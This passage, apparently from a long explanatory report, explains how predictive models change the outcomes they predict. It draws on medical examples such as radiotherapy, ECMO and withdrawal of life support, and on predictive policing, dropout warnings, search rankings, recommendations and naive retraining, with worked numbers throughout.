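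Few studies have measured how far an alert changes a model's apparent accuracy in a live deployment. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, observe that evaluation after deployment has received little attention compared with testing beforehand, and *Validation is not enough* (2026) describes model degradation in real use as insufficiently understood. One practical obstacle is that hospitals may depend on the alerts for patient care, as they did when Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently.

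Some of the available numbers therefore come from simulations. The HealthDay article *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* describes one that used a model for kidney injury and a model for death at the same time. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A simulation's results depend on what its designers assume about how often clinicians respond and how well the treatment works.

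## Can a model keep its accuracy while its use does harm?

A model can keep its accuracy while its use does harm if people withhold a useful treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. Those patients then do worse, as the model predicted, and its accuracy may even seem to improve. By contrast, a successful alert's metrics fall because treatment prevents the events it predicts.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical medical center that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the center decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy,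 and the center now treats only patients who do not benefit from it.

Suppose the center sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 50 of the first group and 35 of the second survived for six months, so the model gives patients in the two groups scores of 0.50 and 0.35. Without radiotherapy, only 15 of the second group survive that long. Because the model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity (the share of survivors who had the higher score) and its specificity (the share of non-survivors who had the lower score).

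| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 35 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 50/85 = 59% | 50/65 = 77% |
| Specificity | 65/115 = 57% | 85/135 = 63% |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises by 0.12. Anyone judging the model by its AUC would conclude that it works better in use than in development.

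Doctors do use predictions to decide when to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They also warn that an accurate model can perpetuate poor care. If one group of patients used to receive worse care, the model correctly predicts worse outcomes for them, and doctors may then withhold effective treatment because the outlook seems poor.

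### When this happens

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group if the group's outcomes are worse after deployment than before. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. A self-fulfilling model can still help patients, for example if those with a good prognosis start to receive an effective treatment that nobody received before.

Their results rely on four assumptions:

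- The model has one input with two possible values, such as slow or fast tumor growth.
- Before deployment, either everyone received the treatment or no one did.
- After deployment, staff treat exactly those patients whose score is above a threshold, and the threshold separates the two groups.
- P(X) stays the same.

Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment can change. If everyone received the treatment before, the low-scoring group loses it. If no one received it, the high-scoring group gains it. The other group's outcomes stay the same, so a model that harms one group also makes outcomes worse on average.

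The AUC then rises if the outcome rates of the two groups move apart and falls if they move closer together. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this by showing that sensitivity and specificity always move in the same direction. In the radiotherapy example, the number of survivors with slow-growing tumors stays at 50 while the total number of survivors falls, so sensitivity rises. Patients with fast-growing tumors also make up a larger share of deaths, so specificity rises too.

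The AUC therefore cannot fall if the treatment makes Y = 1 more likely in both groups. So when Y = 1 means survival and the patients with the best outlook get the treatment, the model is self-fulfilling for any treatment that helps both groups. If everyone received the treatment before the model was used, the model is also harmful.

A harmful model is less likely to keep its AUC when Y = 1 is a bad event, such as a heart attack, and patients at high risk get the treatment. It can then do so only if the treatment makes the event more likely for those patients. This can happen, but regulators usually approve treatments only after trials have shown an average benefit. Harm is therefore more likely to go unnoticed when doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good prognosis.

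The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy before deployment. A high AUC in the original records, or in records from other hospitals, does not guarantee that patients will benefit.

### What a change in the AUC can reveal

Since only one group changes, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether deployment helped or harmed patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight cases, which the following table condenses.

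| Predicted outcome | Who received treatment before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The invented hospital with 1,000 patients belongs in the last, because its model predicts a bad event and no one received the extra treatment before the alert. The model's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.66, a correct sign that the treatment helped. If the treatment had raised the risk of the 200 high-scoring patients from 0.40 to 0.60, there would have been 40 more events and the AUC would have risen to 0.83.

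The table can mislead when its assumptions fail. Doctors often treat some patients of each kind, so changing who gets treated can change the outcomes of both groups. Suppose radiotherapy raises survival from 40% to 60% for slow-growing tumors and from 15% to 35% for fast-growing ones, and doctors used to treat a random half of each group. Out of 100 patients in each group, 50 with slow-growing tumors and 25 with fast-growing ones survived. If the center now treats everyone with a slow-growing tumor and no one with a fast-growing one, 60 and 15 survive. The AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.74, but the total number of survivors is still 75, because the first group gained ten survivors and the second lost ten.

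The AUC can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new drug that helps only one group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to look for past harm when a hospital deployed a model without proper evaluation.

One simulation compared the AUC before and after deployment in many artificial populations to find out how much a harmful model can raise it. In each population, the probability of the outcome depended on the patient's group, the treatment, and how much the treatment effect differed between the groups. The simulation included only treatments that were beneficial on average. Harmful models still raised the AUC, in some cases by more than 0.1. This happened even without an extreme treatment effect or a large difference in effect between the groups, so the problem is not limited to cases like radiotherapy, where the treatment works for one group and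 not the other. The simulation used no patient data, so it cannot show how often harmful models raise the AUC in practice.

### What calibration can reveal

Calibration would have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted that 35% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive but only 15% did. If a model was calibrated before deployment and nothing else has changed, observed survival minus predicted survival is the change in patients' outcomes, so a negative difference means harm. Unlike the AUC, this comparison does not require knowing who received the treatment before deployment. But because it compares outcomes before and after deployment, a new drug or another change in care can produce the same gap.

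Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related theorem. Suppose a model was calibrated on the historical data and its use changes the treatment policy. It stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The proof uses the mixture formula for recorded risk. Write π₀(X) for the share of patients with inputs X who received the treatment before deployment and π₁(X) for the share afterwards. The change in P(Y=1|X) is then

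(π₁(X) − π₀(X)) · (P(Y(1)=1|X) − P(Y(0)=1|X))

The first factor is the change in treatment, and the second is the effect of the treatment. With two groups and two different scores, the model can be calibrated both times only if at least one factor is zero in each group.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion, because it covers only the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the cancer center instead predicts death within six months and gives radiotherapy only to the patients at higher risk, those with fast-growing tumors. The patients with slow-growing tumors lose a treatment that has no effect on their survival, so survival stays at 50% and 35% and the model stays calibrated. But 100 patients avoid the side effects, and the center saves the cost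 of treating them. The model is useful, and its continued calibration is evidence that stopping the treatment did not shorten anyone's life.

The theorem also requires each score to correspond to one kind of patient. Most real models give the same score to many kinds of patients, so opposite treatment effects can cancel out. Suppose the invented hospital's 200 high-scoring patients consist of two groups of 100, each with an untreated risk of 0.40. If treatment lowers the risk to 0.30 in one group and raises it to 0.50 in the other, the average is still 0.40. The model looks perfectly calibrated, although its alert harms half of these patients.

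Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on monitoring deployed models focuses mainly on predictive performance. They argue for also monitoring changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, and they consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use.

### Withholding ECMO

Balcarcel and colleagues give an example of how a similar problem could arise in intensive care. A hospital denies ECMO to transplant patients with severe lung failure because a model built on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates their chance of survival at 9%, just below the 10% cut-off. From 2020 to 2025, these patients die without it. A model retrained on these newer records estimates their chance of survival at 0%, which seems to confirm that the hospital was right to exclude them. ECMO may improve enough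 in the meantime to help these patients, but the hospital cannot find out because none of them receives it.

Suppose the hospital has 100 such patients and 100 others with a 50% chance of survival who still receive ECMO. If none of the first group survives without ECMO, nine more patients die and the AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.83. A calibration check could reveal the change, but only with enough patients. With only 20 transplant patients, there would be a 15% chance of no survivors even if the true survival rate were still 9%.

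The cut-off also wrongly treats a patient's prognosis as a measure of how much treatment would help. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a high risk of death may mean ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot receive a new heart, but that a transplant patient may benefit despite a similar risk. A patient whose chance of survival is 9% with ECMO and 0% without it gains nine percentage points, while one whose chance is 60% with ECMO and 58% without it gains only two. Yet under the cut-off, only the second patient receives ECMO.

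### Withdrawing life support

The best real evidence comes from doctors' prognoses for patients who are unconscious after a cardiac arrest or a severe brain injury. These aren't deployed prediction models, but the mechanism is the same. When doctors expect a very poor recovery, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Withdrawing life support may have been a reasonable decision, but his death would look the same whether or not he could have recovered, so nobody can learn from the prognosis if it was wrong.

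Doctors sometimes decide early to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining therapy. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before judging a comatose patient's neurological prognosis. In *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy*, which covers cardiac arrest patients on extracorporeal life support, the median decision came after two days. Of the 510 decisions, 300 were due to a perceived poor neurological prognosis.

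Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one center between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors might have limited their treatment. Three or four of 38 international experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued.

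In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. That is a low threshold, and the experts were usually pessimistic. All of them put the chance that high in only 227 cases (16%), and at least one put it at 10% or more in 203 (14%). The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and the experts rated their chances as good. But in the other cases the experts knew that the patient had died, and they had learned to judge prognosis in a system where doctors withdraw life support. Their estimates may therefore share the bias that the study tried to measure.

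Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, avoided this problem by comparing hospitals with different practices. They took 497 cardiac arrest patients from two international trials in which doctors had withdrawn life support at least three days after the arrest because of a poor neurological prognosis. They looked for similar patients in South Korea and Italy, in groups where doctors rarely or never withdrew it. They matched patients on factors such as age, how long the arrest lasted and the number of unfavorable signs listed in European guidelines, which include absent eye reflexes and severely abnormal brain activity. A good outcome meant independence in basic daily activities after six months.

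| Comparison | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome in matched patients without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| With South Korean patients | 1 of 298 (0.3%) | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| With Italian patients | 0 of 166 (0%) | 43 of 166 (26%) |

The doctors' poor prognoses were almost perfectly accurate in the records. In the Korean comparison, 297 of the 298 patients had the predicted poor outcome. But the same prognosis would have been wrong for about 55 of the matched Korean patients.

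The whole difference came from patients with fewer than two unfavorable signs. Of the study's 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more signs, none had a good outcome, although doctors there rarely withdrew life support. With so many patients, a true recovery rate above about 1% is unlikely. The guidelines regard a poor outcome as likely only when a patient has at least two signs, so the results support the guidelines but not withdrawing life support from patients who don't meet their criteria. The 18% to 26% rate of good outcomes that the paper's abstract gives for matched patients with an uncertain prognosis covers all the matched patients. About half of those had two or more signs, so the rate among patients with an uncertain prognosis must have been higher.

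The patients with two or more signs also show how a prediction can stay accurate and still matter. Their rate of good outcomes was 0% whether or not doctors withdrew life support, so a model predicting that outcome would have stayed calibrated. But among matched patients kept on life support, 15% in the Korean group and 25% in the Italian group survived with severe disability, while all the matched patients taken off it died. Families may disagree about whether death or severe disability is worse.

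The comparison has weaknesses. The patients taken off life support came from randomized trials, while the others came from observational studies in different countries. Matching can account only for differences the researchers recorded.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding about multiple signs. This German study followed 101 patients at eight hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A third of them had a good outcome after a year. None of the 16 patients with two or more unfavorable signs on their latest test results from the first two weeks had a good outcome, but with so few patients, a true rate of good outcomes of up to about 20% would be consistent with this result.

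The study also shows the danger of deciding early. Among patients who went on to recover well, 18% lacked eye reflexes on the first test, but only 3% did on the last test within two weeks. Goetze and colleagues left out 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. These patients' test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly despite continued care, which suggests that few of the 39 would have recovered.

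Studies of traumatic brain injury have reached similar conclusions. Researchers used data on 1,392 patients at 18 US trauma centers to model how likely doctors were to withdraw life support, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). They concluded that some of the patients who died might have survived, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024). A later Pittsburgh study, described in UPMC's *Timing of recovery after severe traumatic brain injury* (2026), compared matched patients for up to two years after injury. It used data on more than 500 people and found that over a third of patients could regain partial independence if care continued, according to NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* (2026). As in the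 cardiac arrest studies, doctors may have withdrawn life support for reasons that the data do not include, so these estimates could be too high.

Prediction models could make the problem worse by spreading one mistaken prognosis across many hospitals. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that models that learn from the outcomes of their own decisions should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would help if some patients with a poor prognosis still received treatment. In the ECMO example none of them do, so the hospital would have to rely on records from before 2020, when ECMO may have been less effective.

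## How strong are these effects outside medicine?

Outside medicine, some measured effects are very large and others are uncertain. In one experiment, Google's top search result lost almost half its clicks when it moved down one place. Researchers who studied a dropout warning system in Wisconsin could not rule out that it had no effect. Lending and policing are two of the most common examples of predictions that change outcomes, but the standard accounts of them rely on illustrations and simulations.

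### Lending

In the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction, a lender charges a borrower it considers risky a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Fybish and Susnjak open with this example but do not estimate how much a higher rate increases the risk.

A bank cannot easily tell from its own records how much higher rates increase defaults. Borrowers who pay high rates default more often, but the bank charged them high rates because it expected them to default. Suppose borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% pay a higher rate, and 12% of them default. The extra two points could come from the rate, a recession or an error in the model. To find out, the bank could offer a lower rate to a random half of these borrowers. A bank's response to a prediction could also reduce defaults. If it lends less to borrowers with a high predicted risk, their repayments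 are easier to afford, and fewer of them may default than predicted.

When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels, in which decisions based on a prediction determine whose outcomes enter the data. Unlike a higher interest rate, which changes the outcome, a refusal keeps it out of the data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, point out that employers see the performance only of people they hired, and that courts learn about reoffending only for prisoners who were released.

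Suppose 200 people with untidy payment records apply for loans, and 40 of them would default if the bank lent to everyone. Loan officers interview them and approve the 100 with the most convincing explanations, of whom 10 default. The bank's loan data show a default rate of 10% for applicants with untidy records, half the true rate of 20%. If the bank fits a model to these data and approves all 200 applicants without interviews, it will expect 20 defaults and get 40. If the model's estimate is instead too high and the bank refuses every such applicant, it gets no new outcomes with which to correct the estimate. The hospital that stopped offering ECMO to transplant patients had the same problem.

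### Police patrols

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will occur. Police patrol those places and record the crimes they find, and the software uses the new records for its next forecast. The forecasts can therefore change the records even if they do not change the amount of crime, just as nurses find more cases among the patients they watch most closely.

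Ensign and colleagues, whose paper came out at a conference in 2018, study this loop with a simple model. It makes four assumptions:

- One officer visits one of two neighborhoods, A or B, each day.
- On each visit, the officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the neighborhood's true crime rate.
- Only crimes that the officer finds enter the records.
- Patrols do not change the crime rate.

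The records work like a Pólya urn, with a red ball for each incident recorded in A and a black one for each incident in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the matching neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same color.

If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting number of balls of each color. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. The records therefore never show that the two neighborhoods have the same crime rate.

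If the rates differ even slightly, the model sends the officer to one neighborhood almost all the time in the long run. Suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn holds equal numbers of red balls (for A) and black balls (for B). The officer finds a crime in A on 5% of days and in B on 5.5% of days, so only 47.6% of new balls are red. As the share of red balls falls, the officer visits A less often, and the share of new balls that are red falls further. An officer who divided the days in proportion to crime would visit A 47.6% of the time.

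The theorem covers only the long run, which can be extremely long. Ignoring random variation, A's share in this example falls from 50% to 40% only after the number of incidents recorded in B has grown about 86-fold, and to 10% only after it has grown about 31 billion-fold. The share falls faster if the crime rates differ more or if old records drop out of the data.

The third assumption is the most important. Suppose residents also report crimes in both neighborhoods at the true rates, and that reported crimes count as much as those the officer finds. By Ensign and colleagues' formula for this case, the officer ends up visiting A 46.4% of the time instead of 47.6%. They are right that reports reduce the feedback without removing it, but here the remaining error is only about one percentage point. Real reports may be less reliable, since reporting varies by area and type of crime.

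Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with drug-crime data from Oakland, California, comparing the two neighborhoods with the most recorded incidents. If patrols had been divided in proportion to estimated drug use, the neighborhood with the most incidents would have received 56.7% of them. It ended up with all the patrols when the urn model included only crimes found by patrols and each old record had a 1% chance of being deleted each round. They then simulated PredPol, a commercial system, for a year at a time. Its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right proportions, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reported crimes.

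One proposed fix for predictive policing software is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If police go to area A 90% of the time and to area B 10% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the incidents they find in A and 10% of those in B. The remaining incidents are in proportion to the true crime rates. In simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the right proportions on average, though they remained noisy.

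None of this is field evidence. Ensign and colleagues say the runaway loop has been shown empirically, but the 2016 study they cite, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, is also a simulation, with a synthetic population of likely drug users. Ensign and colleagues also cite randomized field trials of predictive policing from 2015. Such trials can show whether patrols reduce crime, but to measure runaway feedback, researchers would have to follow a city through many rounds of forecasts and compare the patrols with a measure of crime that does not depend on them, such as a survey of victims. If patrols deter crime, as their planners intend, the prediction is also partly self-defeating, and the fall in crime could offset the extra crime that patrols record.

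### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. Every year it used more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. School staff could log on to a state website to see the results. High-risk predictions are meant to be self-defeating, because they should lead to tutoring or counseling that helps the student graduate.

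Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether predicting students' chances of graduating affected whether they graduated. They used the cutoffs that turned each student's predicted probability of graduating into a risk label. Students below about 0.755 were high-risk, those between about 0.755 and 0.815 were moderate-risk, and the rest were low-risk. The state recommended that schools first help the high-risk students, who made up about 11% of the total.

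Two students with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 have almost the same chance of graduating, but only one is labeled high-risk. If graduation rates otherwise change smoothly with the score, a sudden jump at the cut-off must be an effect of the label. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It needs no experiment, but it measures the effect only for students near the cut-off. It also compares one label with another, not DEWS with no warning system.

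Perdomo and colleagues compared students within 0.01 of each cut-off, in districts that logged on at least once a year.

| Change of label | Students compared | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| From moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with either a useful effect or no effect. Perdomo and colleagues published the study at a conference in June 2025, two years after DEWS ended.

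Two earlier randomized trials of similar warning systems also found little effect. The US Department of Education began one in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools, published in 2019, had similar results. Neither trial followed students long enough to establish the effect on graduation.

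Wisconsin students graduated more often than the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) predicted. Successful warnings could produce such a gap, but the estimated effect of the risk label is much too small to explain it. Among White students given a 35% chance of graduating, about 80% graduated. Unless help worked far better for these students than for those near the cut-off, where the effect was estimated, most of the gap came from the model's errors.

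One likely reason for the weak effect is that a label does not specify what a school should do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. About a third of districts did not log on in a typical year.

More precise predictions might not have helped much either. Perdomo and colleagues built one model from all the available data and another from data on schools and districts alone. Of the 11% of students at highest risk according to the first model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the second model. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so if an intervention would add five percentage points to either group's graduation rate, it would raise the state's rate by about as much whichever model was used to choose the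 students. Perdomo told the news outlet The Markup (2023) that using data on whole schools or districts is also a more actionable way to improve graduation. However, the model based on that data misses struggling students at good schools.

### Search results

A search engine puts the results it predicts to be most relevant at the top of the page, where people are most likely to click, so the ranking is partly self-fulfilling. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect without Google's involvement, using a browser extension that rearranged search results. For each search, the extension randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes, making any changes before the page appeared. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers made about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google.

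The top result received 43% of clicks when the first two results kept their usual order. When the extension swapped them, it received 24%, so it lost 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, well over half its clicks. The usual second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place.

Whichever result appeared first received the most clicks on average, so click data would seem to confirm each of these rankings. Google's order was still better than the alternatives, since its usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. A search engine can predict clicks well by finding out what people want, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "learning", or by influencing what they choose, which they call "steering". Click counts alone do not show how much each contributes.

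On pages with a shopping box, the combination of boxes, advertisements and a one-place drop reduced clicks on the top result by 66%. This estimate is less certain than the main one because such pages made up only 3.2% of the data. The researchers had recruited the volunteers personally, but the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, which suggests that the main result is not limited to this group.

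The experiment built on *Performative Power* (2022), which proposed measuring a platform's power by the largest average change in users' outcomes it could cause by changing its algorithm. That paper used an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised clicks per view by 21%. A platform's power over its users also matters in law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

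### Recommendations

Recommendations work much like search rankings. A platform predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes that person more likely to watch it. Comparing people who saw a recommendation with people who did not would exaggerate the recommendation's effect, because the platform recommends videos to people who were already likely to watch them.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate these causes with a statistical model of two million Netflix users. They compared people who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not, and divided the difference in viewing into three parts:

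- 51.3% came from selection, because the first group was more likely to watch the title anyway.
- 6.8% came from exposure, the effect of recommending the title to an average user.
- 41.9% came from targeting, because a recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix chooses to show it to.

Exposure triples an average user's chance of watching a title, but this explains little of the difference because the chance starts so low. If it is 0.1%, a recommendation raises it to 0.3%. With the same proportions, a well-chosen user would have a chance of about 1.6% without the recommendation and 3.0% with it. Recommending the title thus accounts for roughly half of the difference between 0.1% and 3.0%. The estimate assumes that, once the model accounts for what Netflix knew about each user, the remaining variation in recommendations is unrelated to users' tastes. The researchers, most of whom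 worked at Netflix, checked part of the model against a randomized experiment and found good agreement.

The effect of improving a recommender is much smaller. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update over 60 days. The updates increased viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles watched by 1.2%. They also shifted viewing from the most popular 5% of titles toward moderately popular ones. Both groups received recommendations throughout, so these figures measure the effect of two months of updates, not the full effect of recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing Netflix's system with a ranking by popularity would reduce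 viewing by 12%.

Some evidence suggests that a recommender can change its own future data. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyzed a week-long campaign from 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform, in which celebrities recorded videos asking viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. until one appeared. The share of users who received such a video rose from 2.3% to 18.5%. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, although the campaign was meant to reduce it, and total use rose by 2.18%.

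Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, and the treated users' feeds had more games and fewer videos about books. Luo and colleagues explain this as the recommender learning from how users responded to the celebrity videos. The randomization makes it credible that the campaign caused these changes, but the explanation is less certain. Users may instead have formed a habit of staying up late, and the recommender may have adjusted to that. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in relative share over those eight weeks, while games gained 3.9%, which is surprising if the recommender had learned to favor celebrity videos.

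### What makes the effect strong or weak

The strength of the effect depends on how many people a prediction reaches, whether anyone acts on it and whether the action works. Let s be the share of people a model flags, a the share of those on whom someone acts because of the flag, and e the average effect of the action. The overall outcome rate then changes by

s · a · e

In the invented hospital, this is 0.20 × 1 × (−0.20) = −0.04, so the event rate falls from 12% to 8%. If DEWS raised the graduation rate of all high-risk students by 4.8 points, the statewide rate would rise by 0.11 × 4.8, or about 0.5 points. That would be about 340 more graduates a year from a class of 65,000.

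The Wisconsin study estimated only the product of a and e. A gain of 4.8 points could mean that every school raised its high-risk students' chances by about 4.8 points, or that half of the schools raised them by 9.6 points and the others did nothing. The state kept no systematic record of what schools did, so the data can't be used to tell which happened, although the first case calls for more effective help and the second for getting more schools to help.

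When a campaign reaches few people, its average effect can also be much smaller than its effect on those it reached. The sleep campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% on average but caused only about an additional 16% of users to receive a reminder. If it worked only through the reminder, it almost doubled late-night use among those users. That effect is large enough for a single video of less than 30 seconds to be a reason for caution about the result.

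Search engines and video platforms act on their predictions themselves, for every user and within moments. In Wisconsin, a counselor had to log on, choose a student and have something useful to offer. Outcomes also took longer to feed back into the model. Wisconsin trained its 2020–21 DEWS model for eighth graders on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016, because it had to wait for them to finish high school.

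Accurate predictions do not always have strong effects. DEWS ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80, but may have had very little effect. The browser extension swapped search results at random, without predicting anything, and redirected almost half of the top result's clicks.

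## What goes wrong when a model is retrained on outcomes it influenced?

A model retrained on outcomes it influenced can underestimate the risk of the patients it helped before retraining. Successful alerts make a model seem less accurate, and teams often retrain models that seem to lose accuracy. Ansari and colleagues warn that hospitals may respond to this apparent decline by updating or even abandoning models that work.

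After the alert goes live in the invented hospital, the 200 high-scoring patients have an event rate of 0.20, so a model fitted to the new records scores them 0.20. That estimate is correct as long as doctors see the old score and treat these patients. But once the new score replaces the old one, doctors who see 0.20 may not give the treatment that lowered the risk to 0.20.

This is naive retraining. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call it "naive updating" and write the old score as ρ₀(X). The old score estimates P(Y=1|X) for patients whose doctors had no score to consult. The new one estimates

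P(Y=1 | X, do[ρ₀(X)])

where do[ρ₀(X)] means that the hospital computes the old score and shows it to staff. If every doctor sees the old score, the records contain no patients from whom the team could directly estimate the risk without it.

### A dangerous drug that starts to look safe

Liley and colleagues give the example of a score for the risk of emergency hospital admission. One input is whether the patient takes a drug that raises this risk. Doctors who see the high scores take patients off the drug, and fewer of these patients need emergency care. If the developers then fit a new score to the prescriptions at the start of the year and the admissions that followed, the new score underestimates the drug's danger.

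Suppose 100 patients take the drug in January, and their yearly risk of emergency admission is 30% if they continue and 10% if they stop. Doctors take 80 of them off it. That year, 6 of the 20 who continue and 8 of the 80 who stop are admitted, so the retrained model puts the risk for patients on the drug in January at 14%. The drug now seems to add 4 percentage points to the risk instead of 20. If doctors therefore leave the next 100 patients on it, 30 of them will be admitted.

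The error arises because the records combine an old prescription with an outcome that followed a new one. If the team had recorded prescriptions again in February, it would have found a 30% risk among the 20 patients still on the drug, unless doctors had kept the drug for those who tolerated it best.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) expect the same problem with ASPRE, which scores the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. A score refitted to these women's outcomes could then dangerously underestimate the risk for similar women in the future.

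### An alert that stops every other year

Suppose the invented hospital retrains its model every year on the previous year's records, and its alert covers patients who score 0.25 or more. Each year, 200 similar patients replace the previous 200.

| Year | Score of the 200 patients | Alert | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Active | 40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Inactive | 80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | Active | 40 |
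| 4 | 0.20 | Inactive | 80 |

Every score matches the previous year's event rate but is wrong by a factor of two in the year when doctors use it. The hospital averages 60 events a year among these patients, compared with 40 if it had never updated the model. Testing each new model on randomly held-out records would not reveal the problem, because those patients' doctors also saw the old score.

Using older records as well reduces the harm. If the hospital fits each model to all its records, starting with one year from before the alert, the average falls more slowly. The alert stays active for four years and is off in the fifth year and every fourth year after that, so the long-run average is 50 events a year.

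The harm also depends on the threshold. If the alert covered everyone scoring 0.15 or more, it would stay active after retraining, and the new score of 0.20 would remain correct. But to choose such a threshold, the team would have to know how much the treatment lowers the risk.

### When the scores settle

The scores can settle if doctors respond to them gradually. Suppose that the share of the 200 patients whom doctors treat is twice their score, so a score of 0.40 leads them to treat 80%. Treatment lowers a patient's risk by 0.20, so the event rate, which becomes the next score, is

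next score = 0.40 − 0.20 × (2 × current score) = 0.40 − 0.40 × current score

With successive retraining, the score goes from 0.40 to 0.24, 0.304 and 0.278, then settles near 0.286. There, the score equals the event rate that results from using it.

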